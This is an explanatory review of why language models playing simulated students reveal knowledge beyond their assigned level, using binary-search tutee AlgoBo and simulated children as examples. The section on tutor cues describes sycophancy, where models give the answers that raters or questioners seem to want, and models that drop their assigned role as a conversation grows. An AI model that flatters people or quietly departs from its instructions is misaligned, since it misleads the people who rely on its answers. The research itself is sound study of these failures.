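# Why language models prompted to play a learner drift from their assigned knowledge level, and how reflect-then-respond pipelines try to prevent it

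## Language models that play a learner, and what counts as drift

A simulated student is a program that behaves like a learner. Trainee teachers practise on simulated students, developers test tutoring software on them, and learners study by teaching them. Many recent ones run on a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text and uses them to continue the text it is given. The designer describes a student, such as a first-year programmer who does not yet understand a certain algorithm, and the model writes that student's side of a conversation.

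The model often doesn't match the description it was given. It may give an expert's answer in its first reply, or start as a plausible beginner and a few exchanges later explain the material better than the person teaching it. That person is the tutor, who may well be a learner too. The model playing the student is the tutee, which designers also call a teachable agent.

### Why the tutee's ignorance matters

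Learning by teaching is a method of study in which learners rework their own understanding of a subject by explaining it to someone else. In *Understanding Tutor Learning*, Roscoe and Chi reviewed research on peer tutoring and found a fairly small benefit, with students who tutored outperforming those who did not by about 0.35 standard deviations on average. They looked for the reason in what tutors do during a session and found that tutors mostly engage in knowledge-telling, delivering what they already know with little elaboration. Better learning is associated with knowledge-building, which is rarer. In knowledge-building, tutors check their own comprehension, connect new material to old and work out things the textbook left unsaid. According to *What and How You Explain Matters*, a paper on agents that ask follow-up questions, tutors do this only when they realise that they do not understand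 something, and a tutee's questions often prompt that realisation.

Roscoe and Chi (2004), in *The Influence of the Tutee in Learning by Peer Tutoring*, measured how the tutee affects the tutor's learning. Undergraduates studied a short text on the human eye for 30 minutes. Seven then taught it face to face to another student, while ten recorded a video lesson for a later student. On a test of definitions afterwards, the face-to-face tutors averaged 33.0 correct ideas and the video lecturers 21.3. Tutors stopped to repair a misunderstanding or pursue a puzzle an average of 3.7 times a session with a tutee in the room and 0.4 times without one. The tutees asked 240 questions about the material. Tutors' answers went beyond the text for 41% of the questions that involved an inference and 14% of those that stayed within the text.

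Seven pairs is a small sample, and the questions were not randomly assigned, so tutors with more to say may have attracted better questions. Larger collections of studies have found effects in the same direction, though. *Learning by Preparing‐to‐Teach and Teaching*, a meta-analysis of 28 studies, found an average gain of 0.56 standard deviations for students who prepared to teach and then taught, compared with students who only studied. Kobayashi (2019), in *Interactivity*, separated such results by the kind of teaching and found gains of 0.84 for teaching face to face and 0.48 for a video or written explanation, though the larger figure is based on only four comparisons. Kobayashi also cites experiments in which explaining to a listener who asked nothing was still more effective than explaining to oneself, so questions cannot account for the whole difference.

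A tutee's mistakes are useful too. In *Interactive Metacognition*, Schwartz, Chase and colleagues had fifth-graders teach a program how a fever works. Some then watched the program answer six quiz questions, while the others answered the questions themselves. Those who watched made nearly three times as many remarks about wrong answers, often blaming their own teaching. All of them went back to the material before the next round, compared with two-thirds of the others.

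A tutor has little to explain if the tutee never asks questions or disagrees. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) raise the concern that, if the tutee is too able, learners may stop explaining, stop checking and accept its answers. They did not measure this effect in human learners.

### Agents that could not know too much

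Designers of the early teachable agents did not have this worry. *Chrysalis* (2025), a paper on a system for comparing teaching with passive study, traces these agents back to Integration-Kid, a 1991 program. The best known is Betty's Brain. *Incorporating Self Regulated Learning Techniques into Learning by Teaching Environments* (Biswas, Leelawong and colleagues, 2004) describes how fifth-graders used it to teach a character called Betty about river ecosystems. The children drew a map with a box for each concept and an arrow for each relation. For example, an arrow might show that more fish means less dissolved oxygen. To find how an increase in one concept affects another, the program follows the arrows between them and combines the increases and decreases along the way.

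The program learns nothing on its own. According to *Teachable Agents*, which describes the same system, its intelligence consists of reasoning over what the children have entered. If a child leaves out an arrow, Betty cannot answer, and if the child draws it wrongly, Betty answers wrongly. Schwartz and colleagues concede that the children are really programming in a graphical language, but they also found a benefit in this. When they ran the agents of 30 sixth-graders on every cause-and-effect question that the subject map allowed, the agents' scores tended to rise with the children's own scores on paper tests. An agent's answers therefore gave the child who taught it a fairly accurate picture of the child's own knowledge.

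SimStudent is a program that learns only from its tutor. In *Learning by Teaching SimStudent* (Matsuda, Keiser and colleagues, 2010), twelve pupils from the sixth to eighth grades taught it algebra. A pupil shows the program a step, such as subtracting 2 from both sides of 3x + 2 = 8, and the program generalises from such examples to if-then rules. It tries a rule on the next problem, and the pupil clicks yes or no. The program accepts that answer whether or not it is correct, so a confused pupil can teach it wrong rules. In this study it started with no knowledge of equation solving, although its designers had built in some guidance on which parts of the screen to attend to and how to group the examples by skill.

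Such agents took a lot of work to build and were limited in conversation. According to *Teach AI How to Code* (Jin, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a SimStudent agent for simple equations required more than a thousand lines of Java. Children who used the first version of Betty's Brain wanted it to react more and ask its own questions. A language model largely avoids both problems because it can converse on almost any school subject after a paragraph of instructions.

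But a language model can already explain the subject, and the designer has to keep the explanation out of its replies. Unlike a right answer from SimStudent, a right answer from a language model is not evidence that somebody taught it well, because, as Song and colleagues point out, giving a model a role does not change what it learned in training. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch the competence paradox.

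### The system prompt and the context

Jin and colleagues built a tutee called AlgoBo for people learning to program, and taught it binary search, which serves as the example throughout. Binary search looks for a value in a sorted list by comparing it with the middle item. Because the list is sorted, each comparison rules out about half of the remaining items. The program keeps a pointer at each end of the range left to search, and after each comparison it moves one pointer past the middle, until it finds the value or the range is empty.

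The first version of AlgoBo was OpenAI's GPT-4 with a system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. Most of the prompt described the student's manner: friendly, apprehensive and helpless, never apologising, and writing at most three sentences at a time. A few lines set the knowledge level, meaning what the tutee should know, not know and wrongly believe at the start. They described AlgoBo as a first-year computer engineering student who knew basic Python, including "while" and "if", but didn't know why the list has to be in order or understand how to update the pointers on each pass through the loop.

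A knowledge level can also include a misconception, a specific false belief that the tutee should keep until someone corrects it. In a later test, Jin and colleagues gave AlgoBo code with the two pointer updates swapped. A student with that belief discards the half of the list that contains the answer.

Each time the tutor sends a message, the model receives the system prompt and the conversation so far, which together make up the context. The context grows with every turn, but the model's weights, the numbers in which training has stored its abilities, stay the same. When a tutor explains why the list must be in order, the explanation is added to the context, but the model could have written it before the tutor did. Teaching therefore mainly changes what the model may legitimately show as a learner. A reader of the conversation has to keep track of that separately, because it can't be inferred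 from the model's abilities.

A short prompt also leaves much of the learner's knowledge unspecified. For example, AlgoBo's prompt doesn't mention the algorithm's running time. AlgoBo could volunteer the running time without contradicting its instructions, but a student who cannot say why the list is sorted is unlikely to know it. Yuan and colleagues want designers to specify in advance which concepts and strategies the simulated learner has available at a given moment, where its errors come from, and how all this changes with instruction.

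### Leakage, drift and learning

Suppose AlgoBo correctly explains why the list must be in order. If the tutor has just explained this, the tutee has learned, which is the purpose of the exercise. Otherwise, the same reply contains competence leakage, which is knowledge or reasoning beyond what the tutee started with or has since learned from the tutor. *Too Smart for Its Own Good* (2026), a study of simulated children in conversation with human teachers, uses the term for any knowledge or reasoning that doesn't match the assigned profile, and counts it as a fault even when the reply is factually correct.

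The field has no standard notation for separating leakage, drift and learning, so the notation here is only a convenience. Let t = 0, 1, 2, ... number the turns of the conversation. Let A(t) be the assigned knowledge, revised by everything the tutor has taught up to turn t, so that A(0) is the knowledge level in the system prompt. Let D(t) be the knowledge and reasoning that the tutee's reply displays at turn t. Leakage is anything in D(t) that lies outside A(t). Drift is growth of that excess as t increases. Learning is a change in A(t), which D(t) then follows.

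One published exchange from Jin and colleagues' first trial shows how to track A(t). The tutee explains that the middle item means little if the items are not in order. The tutor agrees and asks what to do next. The tutee then describes how to set the two pointers, find the midpoint and move one pointer or the other. AlgoBo's prompt had put these two points outside its knowledge. The tutor's message between the two replies taught nothing, so it did not change A(t). The second reply therefore leaks unless an earlier message had covered the pointers.

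A tutee that explains the whole algorithm in its first reply, and keeps doing so, leaks badly but does not drift, because its excess knowledge is as large at the start as at the end. A tutee drifts when that excess grows during the session. For example, it cannot update the pointers at turn 2, but it writes the loop unaided at turn 6 and compares running times at turn 10, although the tutor has taught only the reason for sorting. To establish drift, a researcher has to ask comparable questions at different turns, because tutors tend to ask harder questions as a session goes on, and a harder question may reveal a leak that was there from the beginning.

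Teaching can remove beliefs from A(t) as well as add them. When a tutor corrects the reversed pointer updates, the true belief replaces the false one. If a tutor teaches something false, A(t) should then contain the falsehood, and a tutee that silently corrects it is leaking, even if the correction looks helpful. SimStudent met this condition by design.

It is harder to decide whether an inference counts as leakage. A learner who hears that each comparison halves the range might work out that the search is fast, and it would be odd to call that leakage, but most beginners could not get from the same remark to a finished program. In Betty's Brain, the agent could infer only what followed from the arrows in its concept map. With a language model, somebody has to decide how far a student at the assigned level could plausibly reason. Two careful readers of the same transcript may decide differently,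 so counts of leakage depend on the reader's judgement.

The opposite error is a tutee that fails to show what it should know. AlgoBo is prompted to know "while" and "if", so failing to read a simple condition is as much out of character as reciting the whole algorithm. So is still asking why the list must be in order after a clear explanation. In the notation, the question calls for something in A(t) that is missing from D(t). Yuan and colleagues treat both errors as violations of a single requirement, that the simulated learner neither take expert shortcuts nor degenerate into random noise. A remedy has to address both errors, because a tutee that answered every question with "I don't know" would never leak knowledge, but nobody could teach it anything.

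Jin and colleagues' remedy is, in effect, to keep A(t) in writing, as a stored record of what the tutee currently knows, called the knowledge state. In the Reflect step, the language model extracts new information from the latest messages and uses it to revise this record. In the Respond step, the model retrieves the relevant items from the record and composes the tutee's reply from them alone.

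## Theory: why a model told to know little shows more

A written record of the tutee's knowledge can prevent leakage only if it addresses the cause, and researchers have proposed several. The model may be unable to set aside what it knows, or its training may favour correct answers over in-character ones. The system prompt may lose influence as the conversation grows. The tutor's questions may give the answer away. One competent reply from the tutee may also set a pattern for later ones.

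### Knowledge that a role does not remove

Yuan and colleagues explain the competence paradox by arguing that a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert methods keep shaping its reasoning even when it writes like a beginner. Its reply may then contain the solution, or an expert's solution with an added mistake that disappears when the tutor words the next question differently.

If this is right, a tutee should reveal knowledge it isn't supposed to have from its first reply, and its mistakes should be erratic. Yuan and colleagues therefore set three requirements for a simulated student. Fidelity of error means it applies its misconception wherever relevant, so an AlgoBo with swapped pointer updates should discard the wrong half of every list. Epistemic consistency means its mistakes and explanations follow from the stated limits of its knowledge and stay the same over several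 turns and across problems with the same structure, so AlgoBo should make the same swap for a list of names as for a list of numbers. Boundary of competence means it performs at its assigned level on everything else, so AlgoBo should still read a "while" loop correctly.

Models have difficulty reproducing even a single student error faithfully, and being able to solve the question evidently isn't enough. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025), every model was much worse at producing students' wrong answers than at solving the maths questions. One model solved 92.4% of the questions but scored 66.3% on simulating the students, and another solved 74.1% but scored 40.6%.

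Yuan and colleagues call the advance description they want from designers an epistemic state specification, and they grade such specifications on five levels.

| Level | What the designer specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0, unspecified | Nothing about knowledge, errors or change | A bare instruction to answer as a student |
| E1, static bounded | A fixed set of knowledge or errors | GPTeach, where teaching assistants practise on personas such as a student confused about variable scope |
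| E2, curriculum-indexed | Knowledge that changes with an outside signal, such as position in a course | Agent4Edu, where a proficiency variable and a forgetting curve govern what the student recalls |
| E3, misconception-structured | A stable model of misconceptions that produces the errors | MATHVC, where a controller checks each reply against a version of the problem with planted errors |
| E4, calibrated or learned | A knowledge state and rules of change fitted to records of real learners | An AlgoBo whose rate of learning matches logs of first-year programmers |

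The examples for E1 to E3 are Yuan and colleagues' own, but those for E0 and E4 are illustrations, because they name no system at either level. The first AlgoBo, with its knowledge level fixed in a prompt, would be at E1. The later version, with a stored knowledge state, is harder to place because the scale ranks both how structured the errors are and whether the state changes. For example, Yuan and colleagues put Generative Students, which answers multiple-choice questions from profiles of mastered, unknown and confused concepts, at E3. They require a system to meet the criteria of every lower level, and updating is one of the criteria for E2, yet they describe no updating of those profiles.

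Yuan and colleagues, who describe their work as mainly theoretical, tested none of this and acknowledge that nobody has yet checked whether simulators that follow the specification leak less. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a partial test in *HACHIMI-II*. They added limits on knowledge, reasoning and errors to a role prompt and counted how often the simulated student and the real one were both right or both wrong. Agreement hardly changed on any of three sets of questions (from 0.534 to 0.533 on one and from 0.473 to 0.475 on another). This is evidence against writing the specification into the prompt, but not against enforcing it from outside the model.

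Stored knowledge alone does not explain the leakage. Yuan and colleagues point out that human experts cannot unknow things either, yet they can feign ignorance to draw out a learner's explanation. They attribute the leakage to the lack of anything in a language model that ties its output to an explicit learner state. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to the task. They argue that asking a model to act as a weak student requires it to suppress its knowledge, whereas asking it to predict a particular student's next answer puts that knowledge to use, because the model needs the correct solution to judge where the student will depart from it.

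### Training that rewards correct answers

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a large body of text, which produces a base model that continues text. They then train it on instructions, and often on human ratings, to steer it towards accurate and helpful answers. When the model plays a tutee, a wrong answer suits the role but resembles the answers that this later training discouraged. If the role prompt doesn't make clear which answer to give, the model gives the correct one. Both Jiang and colleagues and *Too Smart for Its Own Good* cite this conflict, along with the model's stored knowledge, as a cause of drift.

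*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) describes an early version of the idea, a "hyper-accuracy distortion". When newer GPT models played the participants in a study, most of the simulated people gave perfectly correct values for obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium. Earlier GPT models did not seem to do this, and the paper tentatively attributes the difference to the training that makes models more truthful. But the newer models may also have known more, so the comparison doesn't show whether training or knowledge caused the difference.

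Comparing one model before and after instruction tuning would be a cleaner test, since the two versions have nearly the same knowledge. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) makes this comparison for a related ability, drawing random items with stated probabilities. In three model families, the instruction-tuned version did worse than its base model, although the base models weren't reliable either. Further pretraining on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) without instructions did not cause this decline. If tutees built on instruction-tuned models also leaked more knowledge than tutees built on the matching base models, instruction tuning would be a likely cause.

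*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the conflict by training models to be wrong. It first brought three small models to at least 90% accuracy on maths problems, then trained them on examples of a misconception. The models meant to play novices became worse at problems they should still have solved, unless the training also included correct examples. The effects of training a model to be right or wrong may therefore be hard to confine to one topic, which would help explain why a model trained to be right in general has trouble being wrong about a specific topic such as pointer updates.

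### A system prompt that loses weight

Stored knowledge and training can explain why a tutee leaks knowledge, but they can't explain on their own why it drifts, because the weights are the same at turn 10 as at turn 1. The context grows with each turn, and *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the system prompt loses influence as this happens.

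In one experiment, two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talked to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction always to reply in French. The researchers then went back to each round and replaced the other copy's message with a fixed test question, because measuring drift requires a comparable question at every round. They scored each new answer with a short program, such as one that estimates the probability that a text is French. Over 200 conversations, the model gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow the other copy's prompt. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still fell by 10%.

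Li and colleagues looked for the cause in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. The weights add up to 1. If every token had the same weight, a prompt of s tokens in a context of n tokens would receive the share

π = s / n.

A 200-token prompt would have half of the attention in a 400-token context, 10% at 2,000 tokens and 2.5% at 8,000. The prompt stays the same length, so its share of attention shrinks with everything either party adds.

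The measured pattern was different. In one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the prompt's share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Equal weights would have produced a smooth decline, whoever was writing. To explain the steps, Li and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which each token is a vector, that is, a direction in a space with many dimensions. The prompt's tokens occupy a narrow cone of directions. They proved that tokens the model writes itself stay close to that cone, while tokens from the other party can widen it. The volume of the prompt's cone, relative to the cone for the whole context, then shrinks roughly as

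ε^(d₂ − d₁),

where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of dimensions that the two cones span and ε is a small tolerance for straying outside them. With ε = 0.1, three new dimensions reduce the ratio about a thousandfold. The derivation leaves out parts of a real model, and the ratio only stands in for attention. Still, it yields a distinctive prediction: the tutor's words weaken the prompt, and the tutee's own words hardly do.

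A model might attend to its prompt less and follow it less without one causing the other. To test this, Li and colleagues raised the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1. At k = 0.5, for example, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. The model then followed its prompt better over 16 turns, although stronger settings lowered its score on a general-knowledge test. This is good evidence that attention matters, but it doesn't prove that fading attention causes all of the drift, since extra attention could also offset drift that has another cause.

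The prompts in this experiment dealt with languages, answer formats, characters and facts to remember, so applying the result to a tutee is an inference. Just as a model goes back to English when an instruction to speak French fades, it goes back to explaining binary search when an instruction not to understand it fades. Fading can explain when such a leak happens, but the content still has to come from the model's stored knowledge.

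Li and colleagues also found that the chat version of LLaMA2-7B gave its system prompt more attention than the base version did. The training that favours correct answers may therefore also help a model stay in its role. If so, comparing base and instruction-tuned tutees would show only the net result of these two opposing effects.

LLaMA2 is an old model, but newer work has found the same fading. *DIAL* (2026) joined ten requests into one conversation and asked only once for a certain concept to appear in the replies. By the tenth turn, two ways of asking scored 0.14 and 0.20 for the concept, against 0.16 with no request. The paper's method, also called DIAL, steers the model at every token, so it doesn't rely on attention to a distant prompt, yet its effect weakened too. Something else in a long conversation may therefore contribute, although DIAL's training on single replies could also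 explain why its effect weakened.

### Whether drift levels off

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) found that drift fluctuated around a level in two tasks instead of growing without limit. This disputes the expectation that a tutee would get further and further from its role if the prompt kept losing weight. In one task, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules while new instructions pushed them to break those rules. In the other, they played shop and airline customers with fixed goals. At each turn, the researchers compared a model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which had the same conversation and the original goal in its context. Their measure of drift, written here as K(t), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and rises as they move apart.

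Dongre and colleagues describe this with an equation for the change from one turn to the next:

K(t+1) − K(t) = a + b·K(t) + noise.

When b is negative, divergence tends to shrink if it is above K* = −a/b and grow if it is below, and its average change at K* is zero. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, they estimated a = 29.2 and b = −1.43, so K* is about 20.4. They interpret the negative b as a restoring force that pulls the model back towards its goal.

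The fit doesn't require such a force. If K(t) were random scatter around a fixed average, with no turn affecting the next, b would be −1. The estimates for LLaMA-3.1-70B were close to that: −1.05 without reminders of the goal and −1.01 with them. The results do count against steady growth in conversations of this length. But GPT-4.1 would be a doubtful reference for a model playing a tutee. If GPT-4.1 leaked knowledge just as fast when it played the same beginner, K(t) would stay flat while both models drifted away from the role.

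A longer experiment found no levelling off. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models play a student with ADHD who chats with a friend about school for 28 turns. The same models also rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 at turn 4 to 7.6 at turn 28. It fell by about 8 points by turn 8, then by roughly 2.4 points every four turns until the end.

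Leins and colleagues see no direct contradiction, because they compared each student with its own early behaviour and not with another model. They also suggest that the goal keeps coming up in a customer-service conversation, whereas the friend never restated the student's persona. Tutoring is probably more like the chat with the friend, because the tutor keeps returning to binary search but has little reason to repeat what the tutee is supposed not to know. However, leakage about a single topic must level off eventually, because a tutee that has explained the whole algorithm has nothing left to reveal.

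### Cues from the tutor

A tutor who asks "And why do we move the left pointer past the middle?" has already revealed which way the pointer goes. The model can infer the expected answer from the question, and its training encourages it to give that answer because human raters tend to prefer agreeable replies. Leins and colleagues say this tendency, called sycophancy, may pull a simulated person towards socially expected behaviour, and students are expected to catch on.

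Under this explanation, leakage depends on what the tutor writes, not on how long the conversation has lasted. The tutee might leak at turn 2 after a leading question and be back in character at turn 10 after a neutral one. But if a question states that the left pointer moves, the tutor has taught that fact, so it belongs in A(t), the knowledge the tutee may legitimately show. The leak is whatever the reply adds, such as the reason for the move or the code for the other pointer.

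Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, propose that any sign that an answer is wrong, even without a hint, leads the model to abandon the misconception and solve the problem again from its own knowledge. To test this, they gave models playing a mistaken student three kinds of feedback. One addressed the student's actual misconception, another addressed a different misconception, and the third said only that the answer was wrong. A model that relies on hints should correct itself mainly when the feedback is relevant, while a model that solves the problem again should do so after all three kinds. Most of the models corrected themselves at nearly the same high rate in all three cases, and few replies switched to the right answer without some reasoning. Much of what looks like agreement with the tutor may therefore be the model using knowledge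 it already had, prompted by the tutor's message.

### The tutee's own earlier replies

A language model continues the text in its context, which includes everything the tutee has said so far. Suppose AlgoBo slips at turn 3 and explains the pointers correctly. The transcript now shows a student who understands pointers, so the most likely continuation is one where the student can also write the loop. That reply makes the next competent reply more likely too. Dongre and colleagues list such "compounding errors" among the usual explanations of drift, though their own results led them to doubt that errors accumulate without limit.

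Once a model has shown knowledge its student shouldn't have, it cannot continue consistently, even if it follows its role perfectly from then on. The system prompt describes a student who doesn't understand pointers, but the transcript contains that student's correct explanation of them. Real students sometimes forget what they have just explained, but a simulated student that did so at every turn would be strange to teach.

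Under this explanation, leakage grows from the first slip, so two sessions with the same prompt and tutor messages could turn out very differently if AlgoBo slipped early in one of them. A run of convincing beginner's replies should likewise help keep AlgoBo in its role.

This explanation could be compatible with Li and colleagues' theory that a model's own words barely weaken the system prompt. Their theory concerns attention to the prompt, and the prompt could keep its share of attention while the transcript offered a competing pattern to follow. The finding that one copy of LLaMA2 adopted the other copy's instructions suggests that text in the context can have this effect, at least when the model didn't write that text itself.

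### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation leads to a different expectation when it acts alone.

| Explanation | First reply | Later replies | What should change the leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge | Leaks | Leak about as much | Removing the knowledge from the weights |
| Training for correct answers | Leaks | Leak about as much | Using the base model instead |
| Fading system prompt | In character | Leak more as the context grows | Giving the prompt more attention |
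| Tutor's cues | Depends on the question | Rise and fall with the tutor's messages | Rewording the tutor's messages |
| Tutee's earlier replies | In character | Leak more after the first slip | Rewriting the tutee's side of the transcript |

Asking the same question in a new conversation and again after a long one separates causes that act immediately from those that depend on earlier turns. *Too Smart for Its Own Good* suggests that both kinds exist. Some earlier leaks recurred when a model was given only the question that had triggered them, and most models leaked more often when they were also given the preceding conversation. But the researchers chose cases that had already leaked once, so these results can't show how common leakage is.

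A conversation's history can affect leakage through its length or its content. To separate the two, a researcher could ask the same question about pointers twice, with ten turns of small talk about the weather in between. If the prompt's influence fades over the conversation, the second answer should leak more. The tutor's cues and the tutee's slips would not predict that increase, because small talk contains neither. Li and colleagues' theory would also predict less fading if the tutee did most of the talking in those ten turns than if the tutor did, while equal weights would predict the same fading in both cases. The researcher could also keep the length the same and replace AlgoBo's competent replies with a beginner's. If leakage then fell, the competent replies were part of the cause.

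The most obvious test of stored knowledge is to remove some of it, but this does little to show which explanation in the table is right. Song and colleagues trained a model to lose part of its knowledge of Python, and its accuracy on test questions fell. Under every explanation, removing knowledge should reduce leakage, because a model can't reveal a method it doesn't know, whether the prompt's influence fades or someone asks a leading question.

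Comparing stronger and weaker models doesn't settle the question either. If stored knowledge were all that mattered, stronger models should leak more. Consistent with this, Do and colleagues found that the models best able to solve the problems were the least sensitive to whether feedback was relevant. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good*, though, the more capable models generally leaked less. A stronger model knows more, but it may also be better at following a role, and which effect is larger could depend on the task.

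The causes can also work together in a single conversation. A leading question at turn 3 might draw a correct account of the pointers from the model's stored knowledge. That account then stays in the transcript while the system prompt's share of attention shrinks. Removing any one of these causes might have prevented the leak at turn 10, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the drift. An experiment that varied two causes at once would be more informative, for instance by comparing short and long conversations, each with and without an early slip. If long conversations leaked only when they contained a slip, length alone would not be enough to cause drift, and correcting the first slip might help more than repeating the system prompt.

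## Transcripts and replayed conversations: how prompted learners come to know too much

A transcript shows what leaked and what the tutor had just written, but it is rarely enough to separate the causes of leakage, because in a real session the context grows, the questions get harder and the tutee's slips accumulate at the same time. Researchers can come closer to testing a cause by replaying the conversation with one thing changed.

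### A tutee made from a prompt alone

Jin and colleagues tested the first version of AlgoBo with 15 people who could read and write short Python programs but did not know binary search. The study was published in 2024 and used GPT-4, so its results come from a model that is now several generations old. The participants took an online lesson on binary search and solved two problems by putting scrambled lines of code in order. Then they taught AlgoBo to write the code for the same two problems.

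AlgoBo's system prompt contained the problem text, the persona described earlier, and two difficulties: the reason for sorting and the pointer updates. It did not instruct the model to keep these difficulties until the tutor had resolved them, or specify what sort of explanation would resolve them.

The sessions produced 31 conversations with 546 messages, which three of the researchers sorted by what each message did.

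| Kind of message | Tutee | Tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for help | 91 | 0 |
| Comprehension (repeating, paraphrasing or explaining the material) | 133 | 61 |
| Sense-making (noticing one's own error or making a new connection) | 12 | 1 |
| Commanding (for example, telling the other to write out the whole program) | 0 | 65 |
| Fixing (telling the other to correct a particular piece of code or knowledge) | 0 | 37 |
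| All messages, including kinds not listed here | 292 | 254 |

AlgoBo asked for help 91 times, as a struggling student would, but it also made more than twice as many comprehension statements as its tutors. Only 15 of the 546 messages built new knowledge, and AlgoBo wrote 12 of those. In one example, the tutor only suggested looking more closely at the "else" statement, and AlgoBo found and fixed the bug. Two-thirds of the participants said its competence made the session awkward. One wrote, "He is so much smarter than me," and another compared AlgoBo to a teaching assistant testing a student.

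The 133 comprehension statements include both leaks and repetitions of what the tutor had taught. In one excerpt, the tutor explains that binary search halves a sorted array and compares the target with the middle value, and AlgoBo repeats this almost word for word. That statement is not a leak, because the tutor had just taught it. The same label covers AlgoBo's account of the pointers, which it gave when a tutor had only asked what to do next, although its instructions excluded that knowledge. Counting the leaks would require comparing each statement with everything the tutor had taught up to that point, and Jin and colleagues report no such count.

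They do report that AlgoBo began by asking for help and became too competent after a few exchanges. AlgoBo may have first leaked knowledge when a tutor first asked for an explanation or some code, which would look like drift because its earlier requests for help gave it little chance to show knowledge. The conversations were also short, averaging about 18 messages, and the study had no second prompt or human tutee for comparison.

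AlgoBo was also too easy to teach. When it asked why the array has to be in order, one participant answered that sorting reduces the number of calculations and makes the search more effective. That describes a benefit of sorting but doesn't explain why a comparison can rule out half the list. AlgoBo accepted the answer and went on to its next question. When a tutee uses its own knowledge to fill the gaps in a poor explanation, the tutor doesn't find out that the explanation was poor.

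### What leaks from a simulated child

The simulated children in *Too Smart for Its Own Good* had far more detailed instructions. Each profile lists what the child has mastered, what the child wrongly believes and how the child should respond in particular situations. Raphael, a third-grader, always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger, so for 325 − 74 he gets 351 instead of 251. He knows his subtraction facts up to 20 and can carry in addition. A first-grader adds by counting on from whichever number comes first and does not know that 6 + 2 equals 2 + 6. Caleb, a fifth-grader, has identified a white powder as baking soda by comparing five properties but does not realise that fewer would have been enough.

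Teachers use these simulations to practise drawing out a child's thinking, so the simulated children should not learn anything, and A(t) should stay equal to A(0). If a teacher explains borrowing, Raphael may follow the directions at the time but must return to his own method on the next problem. Leaks are therefore easier to recognise than in a tutee whose legitimate knowledge keeps growing. However, some of the behaviour that counts as a fault here would count as success in learning by teaching.

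The researchers studied 130 transcripts containing 3,339 utterances by the simulated children. Human annotators had already marked the utterances that broke the profile. Four language models sorted these violations by type, and the researchers decided the cases where fewer than three models agreed. Two types are forms of competence leakage. In knowledge leakage, the child uses knowledge or a procedure that its profile rules out. For example, a teacher asks how many apples remain after taking 30 from 325, and Raphael answers 295, although his method of subtracting the smaller digit from the larger each time gives 315. In metacognition leakage, the child recognises a mistake it should not be able to see, or learns when it should not. For example, when a teacher offers a hint, Raphael replies that this method was his mistake.

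| Task | Utterances | Violations | Knowledge leakage | Metacognition leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding (grade 1) | 958 | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Subtraction (grade 3) | 1,768 | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
| Mystery substance (grade 5) | 613 | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

The percentages are shares of the violations. They don't measure how often simulated children leak knowledge in general, because the researchers chose only transcripts with at least one violation. The 488 violations in 3,339 utterances give a rate of about 15%, but a random sample of sessions would give a lower one.

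Over-competence is clearly the predominant fault in the subtraction and science tasks. The paper describes it as predominant in the adding task too, but there the two kinds of leakage together account for at most 44% of the violations. A simulated child can also know too little, as when Raphael says he doesn't know what 120 − 70 is instead of applying his method and answering 150, or break its profile in other ways, such as refusing to look at its work again. The adding task ran on GPT-4o and the other two on GPT-5.3-chat, so the difference between tasks could come from the model, the profile or the subject.

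Knowledge leakage was much more common than metacognition leakage, possibly because teachers asked for answers more often than they asked the child to assess their own work. The researchers did not control for this, so the difference does not show that models are better at suppressing self-awareness than arithmetic.

### Replaying the leaks

The second half of the study tests whether a leak depends on the conversation before it. The researchers took earlier cases of over-competence from the subtraction and science tasks and resent the teacher's message that came just before each leak. They always included the child's profile but used four different versions of the preceding conversation. The table gives the share of replies that broke the profile for GPT-5.3-chat, the model that produced the original leaks.

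| What came before the teacher's message | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| The original conversation, quoted in the system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| The original conversation, replayed as separate messages | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A new conversation, with the model writing the child's replies afresh | 70.0% | 33.3% |

In the first version, another model (GPT-5) reworded the teacher's question if it didn't make sense on its own. In the last version, GPT-5 adjusted the teacher's lines when they no longer fitted what the child had said. Each case ran three times in each version. The percentages are consistent with as few as 20 subtraction cases and 17 science cases. With so few cases, the difference between 90.0% and 88.3% would be a single reply.

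On subtraction, the question alone was enough to produce a violation in 61.7% of attempts. Much of what looks like drift in a transcript is therefore leakage that a question exposes. Suppose Raphael keeps to his method for 20 turns and then gives a correct answer that he should not know. If the same question would usually have drawn a correct answer at the first turn, his knowledge did not grow during the conversation, and the teacher could usually have exposed the leak by asking it at the start.

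The researchers chose questions already known to cause trouble, so 61.7% is the chance that such a question does so again without its context, not the chance that an arbitrary question makes Raphael leak.

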